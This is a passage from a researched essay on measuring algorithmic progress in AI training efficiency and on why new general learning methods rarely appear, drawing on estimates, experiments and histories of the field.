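Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, gives a still higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of several levels of ability, he found the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line through them to estimate how fast the required compute fell. The median rate was 16× a year, and an average weighted by his own judgment was about 60×. These rates are for catching up with an ability that some model already has, which may be much easier than reaching a new one.

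| Estimate | Period | What it covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019 | Matching AlexNet on images | 1.7× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2012–2023 | Predicting text, pretraining only | 2.8× (1.8× to 5.3×) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Models up to 2025 | Benchmark ability at the frontier | 6× (1× to 50×) |
| MIRI | 2023–2025 | Catching up with earlier models | 16× to 60× |

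### Why the estimates are uncertain

Only Hernandez and Brown retrained the models they compared. The other estimates rely on records of models that different companies built in different ways, and companies often keep their training compute secret.

The researcher Parker Whitfill objected that the 2024 method assumes every developer has equally good software at any given time. If developers with weaker software make up for it with more compute, their models would be no better than rivals' smaller ones. Compute would then look less useful than it is, and the method would attribute too much of the improvement to the passage of time. It would attribute too little if the developers with the best software also use the most compute. Whitfill calculated that progress might be as much as nine times slower than the 2024 estimate.

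Compute efficiency varies a lot between developers and between models. Even after allowing for the developer and release date, a model near the top of the range needs about 41 times less compute than one near the bottom.

Scher's method is sensitive to individual models. GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. If that pace continued for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million. In the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a commenter objected that some models, such as Grok 3, had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient software, which makes any later model look efficient by comparison. The commenter expected that excluding those models would bring the result close to earlier estimates. Scher's overall forecast for catch-up progress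 was 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

Distillation causes another problem. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, called the teacher, and researchers usually count only the small model's compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute, but this apparent gain of more than 30× doesn't include the compute used to train the teacher. The 2025 estimate leaves out distilled models for this reason.

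Anson Ho, who worked on both the 2024 and 2025 estimates, reviewed the evidence in a 2026 essay for Epoch AI, a research group. His best guess is that software progress is about 10× a year once later stages of training are included, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. He finds this rate hard to believe because it implies a roughly millionfold gain in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, even though their architectures are fairly similar. Ho suggests that much of the gain came from better data, and that a few changes to algorithms became more valuable as training runs grew.

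### Retraining the old designs

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained old and new designs to look for the sources of the 22,000-fold gain. They first took a small modern Transformer and replaced one component at a time with an older version, such as an earlier activation function or way of indicating word order, and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same loss. With most replacements, it needed less than twice as much.

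The combined gain was also smaller than the product of the individual gains. In these small runs, a modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, while multiplying the individual gains gives 21.7. Two components may partly solve the same problem, such as unstable training, so adding the second helps less than it would alone.

Gundlach and his co-authors added estimates from other research for three changes they had not tested: 2× for mixtures of experts, 3× for better datasets and 1.6× for better ways of dividing text into tokens. This brought the total to about 76×, about 1/290 of 22,000×.

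The second set of experiments suggests where most of the missing gain came from. The researchers trained Transformers and LSTMs of different sizes and fitted a curve to each:

loss = 1.9 + A × (training compute)^−α

The 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so ten times more compute reduces the removable part of the loss by about 19% for the Transformer but only 14% for the LSTM.

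This difference makes the Transformer a scale-dependent improvement, one whose compute-equivalent gain changes with the amount of compute. The modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as efficient at a loss of 4.4, which takes larger runs to reach. According to the fitted curves, every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. Gundlach and his co-authors did not find this pattern in the changes to the Transformer since 2017. A Transformer with older components had an α of 0.089, almost the same as the modern one's.

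The other scale-dependent improvement was a correction to how developers divided compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any extra compute into a larger model. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind showed with a model called Chinchilla that weights and text should grow at about the same rate. A run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP shows the difference:

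| Recommendation | Weights | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | About 50 billion | About 43 billion |
| Chinchilla, at 20 tokens per weight | About 10 billion | About 210 billion |

Both runs use the same compute, but the second should have a lower loss. The gap grows with the size of the run, because the balance set by the 2020 rule gets further from the best one.

Gundlach and his co-authors then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. They estimated a total gain of 3,360× over the LSTM, made up of three factors:

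- The switch from the LSTM to an early Transformer gave 352×.
- The Chinchilla correction gave 3.7×.
- All the other changes gave about 2.6×, including mixtures of experts.

Because these factors multiply, the researchers compare their logarithms. The logarithm of 352 × 3.7 is 88% of the logarithm of 3,360, so they attribute 88% of the gain to the first two changes. The first version of their paper extrapolated further, to a 2025 budget of 2 × 10^23 FLOP, and attributed 91% to them. Summaries such as *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* still use that figure. The revised total is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000×, and the researchers suggest that better data, tokenizers, many small innovations or errors in their curves could explain the difference.

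Neither of the two large changes is a new learning algorithm. The Chinchilla correction only fixed a mistake in how developers used the Transformer.

### How far the small runs can stretch

The largest models in these experiments had 29 million weights. By the six-operations rule, the longest runs used around 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 budget was on the order of 100,000 times larger. Extrapolating that far turns a small error in a curve into a very large one. If the difference between the two values of α were 25% smaller or larger, and the curves still matched the experiments at 10^16 FLOP, the total gain could be anywhere from 485× to 35,860×. The first two changes still account for most of the gain across that range, so the 88% figure is more robust than the 3,360× figure.

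The comparison also depends on how well the LSTM was set up. Gundlach and his co-authors tuned its step size as carefully as the Transformer's, and found that one layer worked better than two. But researchers have spent much more time learning how to scale Transformers than LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. Training on longer sequences might widen it, because each sequence was only 128 tokens long, which gave the Transformer little chance to benefit from its direct links between distant words.

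The parallel LSTM from the *ParaRNN* experiments is a reason to doubt the largest figures. Its perplexity was only about 8% higher than that of a Transformer of the same size. If the curve above applied to those models, the Transformer would need about 2.4 times less compute to match the LSTM, far below the 77× that Gundlach et al. estimate for the compute budgets of 2017. The two experiments used different text and different versions of the LSTM, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that some of the Transformer's advantage over a 2012-style LSTM came from improvements that an LSTM can also use.

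### One series of models, two growth rates

Gundlach and colleagues argue that a rate of algorithmic progress means little without a stated baseline, because the gain from an algorithm can depend on scale. In their example, a company adopts a modern Transformer with a mixture of experts, then trains a larger one each year without changing the design. Its compute-equivalent gain over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, because the Transformer's advantage increases with scale. If the baseline is an ordinary Transformer, the gain stays at 2× and the growth rate is zero.

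The 2024 estimate can therefore show steady exponential progress even if researchers discovered very little after 2017. The compute used for notable models grew about fourfold a year during the period the estimate covers, which would have made the Transformer more valuable each year even without new ideas.

Scale dependence inflates estimates of progress less when the baseline is updated often. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates scale dependence with invented numbers, in which a mixture of experts gives a gain of 1.1× at 10^20 FLOP and 4× at 10^25. Someone who compares today's models with those of many years ago would count the whole increase as progress. Davidson guesses that AI companies measure progress every few months, against methods they used recently and at similar scales, in which case scale dependence would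 add little to their figures.

### Data and model design

Several researchers think better data explains most of the recent gain. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) recalls few algorithmic improvements from the previous three years or so that had a massive effect. The main ones he names are reinforcement learning on checkable answers and mid-training, a stage between pretraining and the final training. Both depend heavily on good datasets. He considers most of the others, including the Muon optimizer, minor compared with better data.

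In September 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author J. Han tested the idea by separating data from design. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe and one public collection of text. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model from Ai2. The earliest text collection was OpenWebText, which contains pages that Reddit users had linked to, and the latest was UltraFineWeb, for which a trained classifier picked useful pages from across the web. They trained small models on different combinations of recipe and text, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

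With 10^19 FLOP of compute, six years of better data gave a 12.0× gain (1.51× a year), and six years of better model recipes gave 3.7× (1.24× a year). Patel and Han also compared the 2019 recipe on 2019 data directly with the 2025 recipe on 2025 data, and found a total gain of about 15×, or 1.57× a year. If the data and recipe gains were fully independent, they would multiply to about 44×, or 1.87× a year.

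Part of the gain from better recipes therefore disappears when the data is better too. One possible reason is that better data lets a model reach the 2019 score with a much smaller training run, where better recipes may help less. The two kinds of improvement may also overlap, as the components Gundlach and his co-authors studied did when combined. Patel and Han report, however, that the two kinds of gain are mostly independent, because a model that adds a fixed effect for each recipe to one for each dataset explained 88% of the variation in test scores. That test used a single compute budget and one training run per combination. It also measured gains in benchmark points, and the same number of points does not always correspond to the same saving in compute.

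The small scale may also exaggerate the importance of data. The largest training runs of 2025 likely used well over ten million times as much compute as Patel and Han's largest. Poor text wastes a large share of a small network's limited capacity, but matters less to a large network, which has capacity to spare. Strict filtering can even harm a large network, because the remaining text may run out and the developer then has to repeat it many times.

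Model recipes may matter more at large scale. Patel and Han note that many changes to model design were meant to make large training runs possible, by keeping gradients stable or reducing memory use. A change that keeps a huge run from failing may not improve a small run that would have succeeded anyway.

The benchmarks also favor some kinds of data. Models trained on the Pile, a varied collection that includes patents, computer code and legal opinions, scored much worse than models trained on the 2019 text. Patel and Han think this is because their tests are mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, so learning to read patents does little to raise a model's score. The datasets might rank quite differently on a programming test.

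### A 600-fold fall in cost

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, also doubts that core learning algorithms are improving quickly. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, sorts progress into five categories:

- Changes to the core learning algorithm, such as architectures and optimizers. Apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, he thinks these have made training less than 10 times more efficient since 2018, or roughly 30% a year.
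- Methods that let models handle longer texts, which he considers important but cannot quantify.
- Engineering that makes better use of particular chips.
- Better data, including expert-written examples and distillation.
- New abilities that are hard to express as savings in compute, such as reasoning and the use of images.

Byrnes checked his account against nanochat, a small language model that Andrej Karpathy released. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's chips for a week, at a cost of about $43,000. Seven years later, nanochat matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests after about three hours of training, for $73. That is about 600 times cheaper, and Byrnes suggests the following split:

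| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× |
| Engineering for particular chips | 2.5× |
| Better data | 8× |

The factors multiply to 600. Byrnes estimated them rather than measuring them, and he admits that he wrote the essay quickly and has never trained a language model. Excluding the savings from hardware and engineering leaves 40× over seven years, or about 1.7× a year. That is close to Patel and Han's 1.57× and the same as Hernandez and Brown's rate for images.

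Byrnes uses the engineering category to question a much higher estimate from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who guessed in 2025 that progress was about 4× a year. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity, buys more chips, and finds that the connections between them cut this to 40%. Its engineers then restore it to 60%. Someone inside the company could reasonably call that a gain of 1.5×. An outsider would see more chips running at the same efficiency and count the change as growth in compute. Adding the two figures would count the same gain twice. Engineering gains are also limited, since a company cannot use more than 100% of its chips' capacity.

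*I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reader's reply to an earlier version of the essay, points out that Gopher, a 2021 model, needed about a tenth of the compute that two open model families from 2023 needed to reach the same score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage. None of the developers had used distillation, and no algorithm described in the Gopher paper obviously explained the gap. This is good evidence that the details of a recipe can matter a great deal, but it does not show that recipes improve steadily over time, because the oldest model was the most efficient.

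### Gains after pretraining

Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in model capabilities. Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on dividing compute, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. Anthropic used less than 10^26 FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some of the most capable models available. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish made a similar point about algorithms, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. He also said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. If so, its experience may not be typical.

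Kaplan's statement can be consistent with the small gains that Byrnes and Gundlach attribute to most algorithms if "algorithmic progress" includes data and training after pretraining, because the small experiments left out reinforcement learning altogether. If the term covers only architectures and optimizers, one side is probably wrong about recent years.

Kaplan's own figures show that the later training matters a great deal. He compared each model's pretraining loss with its score on Anthropic's version of an index that grew out of the 2025 work on combining benchmarks. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives these numbers for OpenAI's models:

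| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text better than GPT-4o and scores 10 points higher. The reasoning models o1 and o3 predict text about as well as GPT-4o but score 15.5 and 22 points higher than it. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

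Better pretraining cannot explain most of these differences, but they come partly from using more compute, not just from better software. Reinforcement learning adds training compute, and reasoning models also do more computation each time they answer a question. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the first reasoning models improved on science and mathematics tests about as much as they would have with 10 times more pretraining compute. No one outside the AI companies has enough data to estimate how quickly this kind of training has improved since.

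In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi infers from OpenAI's published losses that almost all its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pretraining, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. The loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then fell quickly in 2026. A change in how the models divide text into tokens might have distorted the comparison. A flat loss could also hide some software progress, because a company can use better pretraining methods to reach the same loss with a smaller, cheaper model.

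AI systems now do some of this research themselves. The evaluation group METR attributes most of a recent doubling in Anthropic's pace to these systems, as quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

### Which estimates conflict?

The estimates agree most closely on the gain from changes to model design since the Transformer. Gundlach and his co-authors put it at about 2.6× by 2023, excluding the Chinchilla correction. Patel and Han measured 3.7× between 2019 and 2025, and Byrnes suggested 5× for nanochat. Byrnes relied partly on the first version of Gundlach's paper, so his figure is not independent. All three correspond to only about 1.2× or 1.3× a year, which supports the claim that major new methods are rare, at least as measured by savings in pretraining compute.

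The highest estimates are consistent with these numbers because they include much more. Scher's 60× a year includes gains from training after pretraining and from models learning from earlier ones, and it applies only to abilities that other models already have. Ho's 10× also includes gains from training after pretraining. A company could improve its architecture by 25% a year and still need 10 times less compute each year for the same ability, if better data and reinforcement learning supplied the rest of the gain.

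The estimates for data are harder to reconcile. Patel and Han found a 12.0× gain, while Gundlach and his co-authors cite a larger comparison in which most older web datasets were within 3× of each other. That comparison used 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP, which is 10 to 1,000 times more compute than Patel and Han's largest runs. Data may matter less as models grow, as Patel and Han suspect. But that comparison also reported a 10× gain for its own new dataset, so Patel and Han may have included better modern data.

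Researchers also disagree about what would happen if training runs stopped growing. Gundlach and his co-authors think progress could slow substantially, because the largest gains they found depend on ever larger runs. Ho points out that models improved in the year before his essay even though training compute grew little, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale-dependent algorithms. Anthropic's 2026 models also support Ho's view. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since researchers need it to test new ideas as well as to train the final model.

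## Why does research so rarely produce a new general method?

Far more people work on machine learning now than in the 1980s, and they have millions of times more computing power. Yet every leading language model still learns by backpropagation. Perhaps few general methods exist, or they are hard to find. Researchers may have found good ones and dropped them because they ran badly on existing chips, scored poorly on standard tests or attracted no funding. They may also have had little reason to look, because the old methods kept improving.

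### How often do algorithms of any kind improve?

*How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) uses 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace the history of 113 algorithm families, each consisting of all the algorithms that solve the same problem, such as sorting a list. The paper counts a new algorithm as an improvement if the number of steps it needs on the hardest inputs grows more slowly with the size of the problem. For example, replacing an algorithm that takes n steps with one that takes log₂ n halves the work for a list of four items, but cuts it by a factor of about 50,000 for a list of a million.

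About half the families improved little or not at all, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, usually because someone found a practical way to do a calculation that had been far too slow. The average family had eight algorithms, but only 1.44 of the seven after the first were improvements. Roughly four in five later algorithms therefore failed to beat the best earlier one by this measure, although some were probably simpler or used less memory.

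Progress on these problems also slowed. In the 1970s, computer scientists found the first algorithms for 23 new families and better algorithms for 34% of the existing families. Both figures fell in later decades. One possible reason is that many problems had no room left for improvement. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that about half of the problems in such a collection already have algorithms with the best possible growth rate.

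Backpropagation also leaves little room to reduce the computation used in training. By the six-operations rule, even a method that found the same gradient with no extra computation would reduce the total only threefold. A much better learning algorithm would have to improve something else, such as how much it learns from each example.

Sherry and Thompson's history is only a loose guide to machine learning. It covers exact algorithms, which are guaranteed to solve a precisely defined problem correctly, whereas learning algorithms have no such guarantee. It also tracks progress on particular problems, not the invention of general techniques. For example, it includes huge improvements in arranging a search tree efficiently and in choosing the best order to multiply a chain of matrices. Both improvements came from dynamic programming, the 1950s technique behind Q-learning, but the history doesn't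 record the invention of dynamic programming. It therefore gives good reason to expect large advances to be rare, but it doesn't measure how often people invent general methods.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Economists have found that in many fields, sustaining the same rate of progress takes more and more research effort. The best-known example in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. Keeping up that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

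Some people object to this way of measuring productivity, and an OECD essay explains their objection with an example from farming. Suppose a field yields 100 units of grain and research adds 1.5 units every year. The yield grows by 1.5% at first, but by only 1.0% once it has reached 150. By Bloom and colleagues' measure, research has become less productive, although the same effort still adds the same amount of grain.

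In a 2020 master's thesis, Tamay Besiroglu compared progress in machine learning with research effort and concluded that research productivity was falling in that field too. The newsletter What's New Under the Sun discusses the thesis alongside the work of Bloom and colleagues.

More recent figures suggest that research productivity in AI is falling very steeply. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that research effort at leading AI companies and the efficiency of their algorithms have both grown about threefold a year. Each tripling of efficiency therefore takes three times as much effort as the one before. At that rate, productivity falls 18-fold in less than three years, whereas the same fall in chip research took decades.

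This comparison is rough because the efficiency estimate covers 2012 to 2023, while the staff figures behind the effort estimate are from 2022 to 2025. "Effort" also includes much work on data, engineering and larger training runs, and probably very little of it goes into finding a replacement for backpropagation. The numbers are decent evidence that compute savings in general take more work each year, but they provide almost no evidence about how hard it is to find a new general method.

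*Are new ideas in AI getting harder to find*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that AI papers had more authors and more citations on average in 2023 than in 1983. This is indirect evidence that each advance requires more prior knowledge than before. But larger experiments also need larger teams, and citations may rise because there are more papers.

### The hardware lottery

A good idea can fail because the available computers run it badly. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is named for cases where an idea wins because it suits existing hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

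Hooker's main example is deep learning. Ordinary processors were bad at the large matrix multiplications that neural networks need, and most of the specialized AI computers of the 1980s were better suited to programs that reasoned with logical rules. The two main AI programming languages, LISP and Prolog, were also designed for such programs. Neural networks became practical only after researchers started using graphics chips to train them. In 2012, a Google project used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognized cats. A year later, another group did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

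Hooker worries that today's chips give deep learning the same kind of advantage over its rivals. Suppose a new kind of network needs half as many operations as a standard one, but a chip built for matrix multiplication performs them at a tenth of its usual speed. The new network then takes five times as long to train, and most researchers will abandon it. Capsule networks, an alternative design for image recognition meant to cope better with rotated objects, may be a real example. In 2019 two researchers reported that they ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on AI chips. A new chip takes two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop, so manufacturers prefer to design for methods that already have customers.

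It is hard to know what would have happened on different hardware, as Hooker acknowledges. Capsule networks might have disappointed on any chip. Researchers also have more control than the word "lottery" suggests. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they develop algorithms for unreleased chips, which also creates demand for those chips. They can instead rework an idea to fit the chips they have, as they did with the parallel LSTM and with the recurrent layers now used in some very large models.

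*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that hardware designed for Transformers may have held back text diffusion, but K2-Horizon's diffusion add-ons now speed up text generation on such hardware. The same article points out that the hardware lottery can also accelerate progress, because researchers concentrate on methods they can use immediately. So hardware can delay an idea by decades, but nobody knows how many good ideas it has permanently kept out of use.

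### Benchmarks and monoculture

A benchmark is a shared task, with a dataset and a score, that lets researchers compare methods directly. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) traces the dominance of benchmarks in AI to DARPA, the US military's research agency. In 1985 a DARPA manager proposed contests in speech recognition to show what the agency's money was achieving. The first contest, in 1987, had two entrants, one based on hand-written rules and the other on a statistical method from the 1960s that linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering". The statistical system won narrowly that year and easily the next.

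Researchers later came to depend on benchmarks for success too. Koch and Peterson write that major machine learning conferences came to expect a record score from most papers. The safest way to set a record is to make a small change to the current best method. A new method usually starts out worse than one that thousands of people have spent years tuning, so expecting records discourages work on new methods.

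Koch and Peterson estimated the number of papers published on different machine learning methods between 1993 and 2018. They found that work on neural networks began to grow rapidly in 2013, while work on the other main methods stagnated. They also describe how papers used to plot accuracy against the number of training examples, which showed which methods learned well from little data. Later papers usually had a table of final scores instead. Such a table would hide the advantage of a learning algorithm that was better mainly because it needed less data.

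*The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a related study, adds that benchmarks and deep learning reinforced each other. Large networks are hard to understand, so reviewers had little besides scores to judge them by, and large networks scored very well. The scores can mislead. According to *Position* (2026), which argues for judging papers by their ideas, which method wins often depends on the test researchers choose, and random variation between training runs can be larger than the reported improvement.

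But benchmarks also helped deep learning overcome prejudice. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), a collection of researchers' opinions, Andrew Gordon Wilson argues that without ImageNet, the field might have taken many more years to accept deep learning, or might still not have accepted it. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, concludes that benchmarks broke the statistical rule that test data should stay locked away, and so "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did."

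The dates of deep learning's core methods give mixed support to Koch and Peterson's argument. Most of the methods appeared before benchmarks spread through the field, but the Transformer and diffusion models appeared long after, and the Transformer's inventors supported their design with record translation scores. Benchmarks seem to favor new ideas that score well immediately over those that need years of tuning. The publication data show that the field narrowed, but not that it lost anything, since researchers may have left the other methods because deep learning worked better.

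### The perceptron controversy

Neural networks themselves went out of fashion in the 1970s. The usual story blames *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who proved that networks without trainable hidden layers cannot learn certain simple tasks. The standard example is a unit with two on-or-off inputs that should switch on when exactly one of them is on. The unit switches on if its total is greater than a threshold t, and the inputs have weights a and b. The task sets four conditions:

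- When both inputs are off, the total is 0 and the unit must stay off, so t cannot be negative.
- When only the first input is on, the unit must switch on, so a is greater than t.
- When only the second input is on, the unit must switch on, so b is greater than t.
- When both inputs are on, the unit must stay off, so a + b is at most t.

If a and b are both greater than t, then a + b is greater than 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so a + b is also greater than t. This contradicts the last condition, so no weights can do the task. A network with two hidden units can do it, but in 1969 neural network researchers had no good way to train hidden units, and Minsky and Papert suspected that adding layers would be fruitless.

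The sociologist Mikel Olazaran, who interviewed people on both sides for a 1996 history of the controversy, found the usual story too simple. Neural network researchers already knew that single-layer networks were limited. But many people took the book as proof that the whole approach had failed. At the time, researchers in symbolic AI, which uses hand-written rules, were having success and competing for the same US funding. Some neural network researchers carried on, including Amari and Fukushima in Japan.

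This neglect may well have delayed backpropagation. Werbos had the method by 1974 and found little interest in it. The neglect probably did much less to delay modern deep learning, which also needed faster chips and larger datasets. Deep networks fell out of favor again before 2012. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) recounts that many machine learning researchers in that period considered them impractical and theoretically inelegant.

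Funders now favor deep learning. Koch and Peterson report that the US government spent more than $6 billion on AI research in 2022, while Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least $20 billion. Industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021, according to a 2023 article in *Science* by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson. An Apple scientist told Koch and Peterson that adding data and compute guarantees some improvement, whereas breakthroughs are unpredictable. Companies that have to justify their spending will usually prefer the guaranteed improvement.

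More generous funding would not necessarily produce more variety. In *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), senior language researchers recall the "patient money" that DARPA used to give without asking for specific results. But when neural networks were out of favor, much of such funding in AI went to symbolic AI. Industry has also produced new ideas, including the Transformer, which Google researchers invented. Koch and Peterson cite research suggesting that company work in AI is less innovative than academic work, but this does not show how many general methods universities would have found with more money.

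### Why a cheap test can reject a good method

Researchers usually try a new idea on a small model first. This works badly for scale-dependent improvements such as the Transformer, whose advantage over the LSTM grows with training compute. Suppose a new method needs twice as much compute as the old one in a small test, but its relative efficiency doubles with every tenfold increase in the size of the run:

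| Size of test | Efficiency compared with the old method |
|---|---|
| 10^17 FLOP | 0.5× |
| 10^18 FLOP | 1× |
| 10^20 FLOP | 4× |
| 10^22 FLOP | 16× |

A researcher who can run only the smallest test will reject the method. To see the fourfold gain, the researcher would have to use 1,000 times as much compute on a method that had just failed that test.

The problem is worse because a new method's first version is rarely well tuned. If bad settings waste half its compute, a twofold advantage disappears, but a 28-fold advantage is still 14-fold. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, concludes that scale-dependent methods get easier to find as compute grows. If nobody had discovered the Transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would now beat an LSTM by a margin researchers could hardly miss.

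Small tests also make some methods look better than they are, as with the Muon optimizer and strict filtering of training data. A company that tests many ideas this way may therefore pick the wrong ones.

If this explanation is right, larger budgets will reveal methods that earlier researchers could not have recognized. But few universities can afford tests at the largest scales, so the discoveries may happen inside companies that do not publish them.

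### How much compute does a discovery take?

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) added up the compute used to develop 36 innovations in the pretraining of two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. All the training runs in the original Transformer paper together took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. LeCun's 1989 workstation would have needed more than five million years to do that much computation. The largest training runs of 2025 likely used over two million times as much compute as all the Transformer paper's runs combined.

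A modest laboratory could have developed most of the innovations. A quarter needed almost no training compute because they only made the same calculations run more efficiently. About half would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, or with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. But among innovations that used significant compute, the amount rose about 2.5-fold a year, while the compute a dollar buys rose only about 1.3-fold. So the cost of the experiments behind a typical innovation nearly doubled each year.

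Barnett's figures cover published experiments but leave out most of the compute used in the search, including failed attempts, unpublished trials and many of the later tests at larger scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. The catalog also includes only innovations that somebody had enough compute to test, so it would miss a good method whose benefits only show with a hundred times more compute.

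More researchers might make up for a shortage of compute by choosing experiments more carefully. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, looked for evidence in the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. As compute got cheaper relative to salaries, did the companies use more of it per employee? In their basic model,

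compute per employee = constant × (wage / price of compute)^σ

where σ measures how easily staff and compute can replace each other. The estimate of σ was 2.58. If wages double relative to the price of compute, a company then uses 2^2.58, or about six times, as much compute per employee. Such a large change suggests that the two are good substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu's alternative model assumes that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the company's biggest AI models, so each experiment gets more expensive as those models grow. They estimated a σ of −0.10 under this assumption. A negative value makes no economic sense, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

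We cannot tell from the data which of these opposite answers is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company for one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. The same training figures therefore appear on both sides of the equation in the alternative model, and they warn that this model's result could be badly wrong.

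### The Bitter Lesson

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Richard Sutton, who developed temporal-difference learning in the 1980s, gave a reason to expect few new methods. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) summarizes his argument as follows. AI researchers repeatedly tried to build their own knowledge into their systems, but breakthroughs more often came from simple algorithms that could use growing amounts of compute.

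If Sutton is right, the shortage of new methods may not be a failure of research. A researcher in 2020 could spend years looking for a replacement for gradient training, with a high risk of finding nothing, or train a larger Transformer and be fairly sure of getting a better model. François Chollet, the creator of the programming library Keras, told Koch and Peterson that he expected researchers to look for new directions once the current approach stopped producing improvements. By 2026 that had not happened, and reinforcement learning on checkable answers had given the old methods another large source of improvement.

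The essay argues for general methods over hand-built knowledge, but it does not show that the general methods of the 1980s are the best. The Transformer is a good counterexample to that stronger claim, because it is a simple, general design that made better use of growing compute than the LSTM. Success with old methods can explain why people stopped looking for new ones, but we can't infer from it how much they would have found if they had kept looking.

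Sutton himself does not think current methods are enough. In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that language models learn to imitate what people write instead of pursuing goals and learning from the results of their own actions. He also objected that they do not keep learning from experience once they are in use. He was unsure whether they were an example of his lesson, because they depend on huge amounts of both compute and human knowledge. He expected systems that learn mainly from their own experience to overtake language models.

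Reinforcement learning on checkable answers only partly meets Sutton's objection, because it still builds on pretraining and normally stops when training ends.

### Which explanations have data behind them?

The scale problem has the most direct evidence, because researchers have trained Transformers and LSTMs at several sizes and measured how the gap between them grows with size. Sutton's explanation is also well supported as an account of researchers' incentives, since larger models trained with old methods kept getting better. Together, these explanations can account for much of the pattern since 2012.

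Falling research productivity is well documented in several industries and fairly likely in machine learning. But the decline describes the problem more than it explains it, because any of the other reasons could cause productivity to fall.

The long wait for deep learning is a very strong case of the hardware lottery, but there is little other evidence for it. There is good evidence that benchmarks and funding narrowed what researchers worked on. It is plausible that this made the field miss an important general method, but there is no data to support that.

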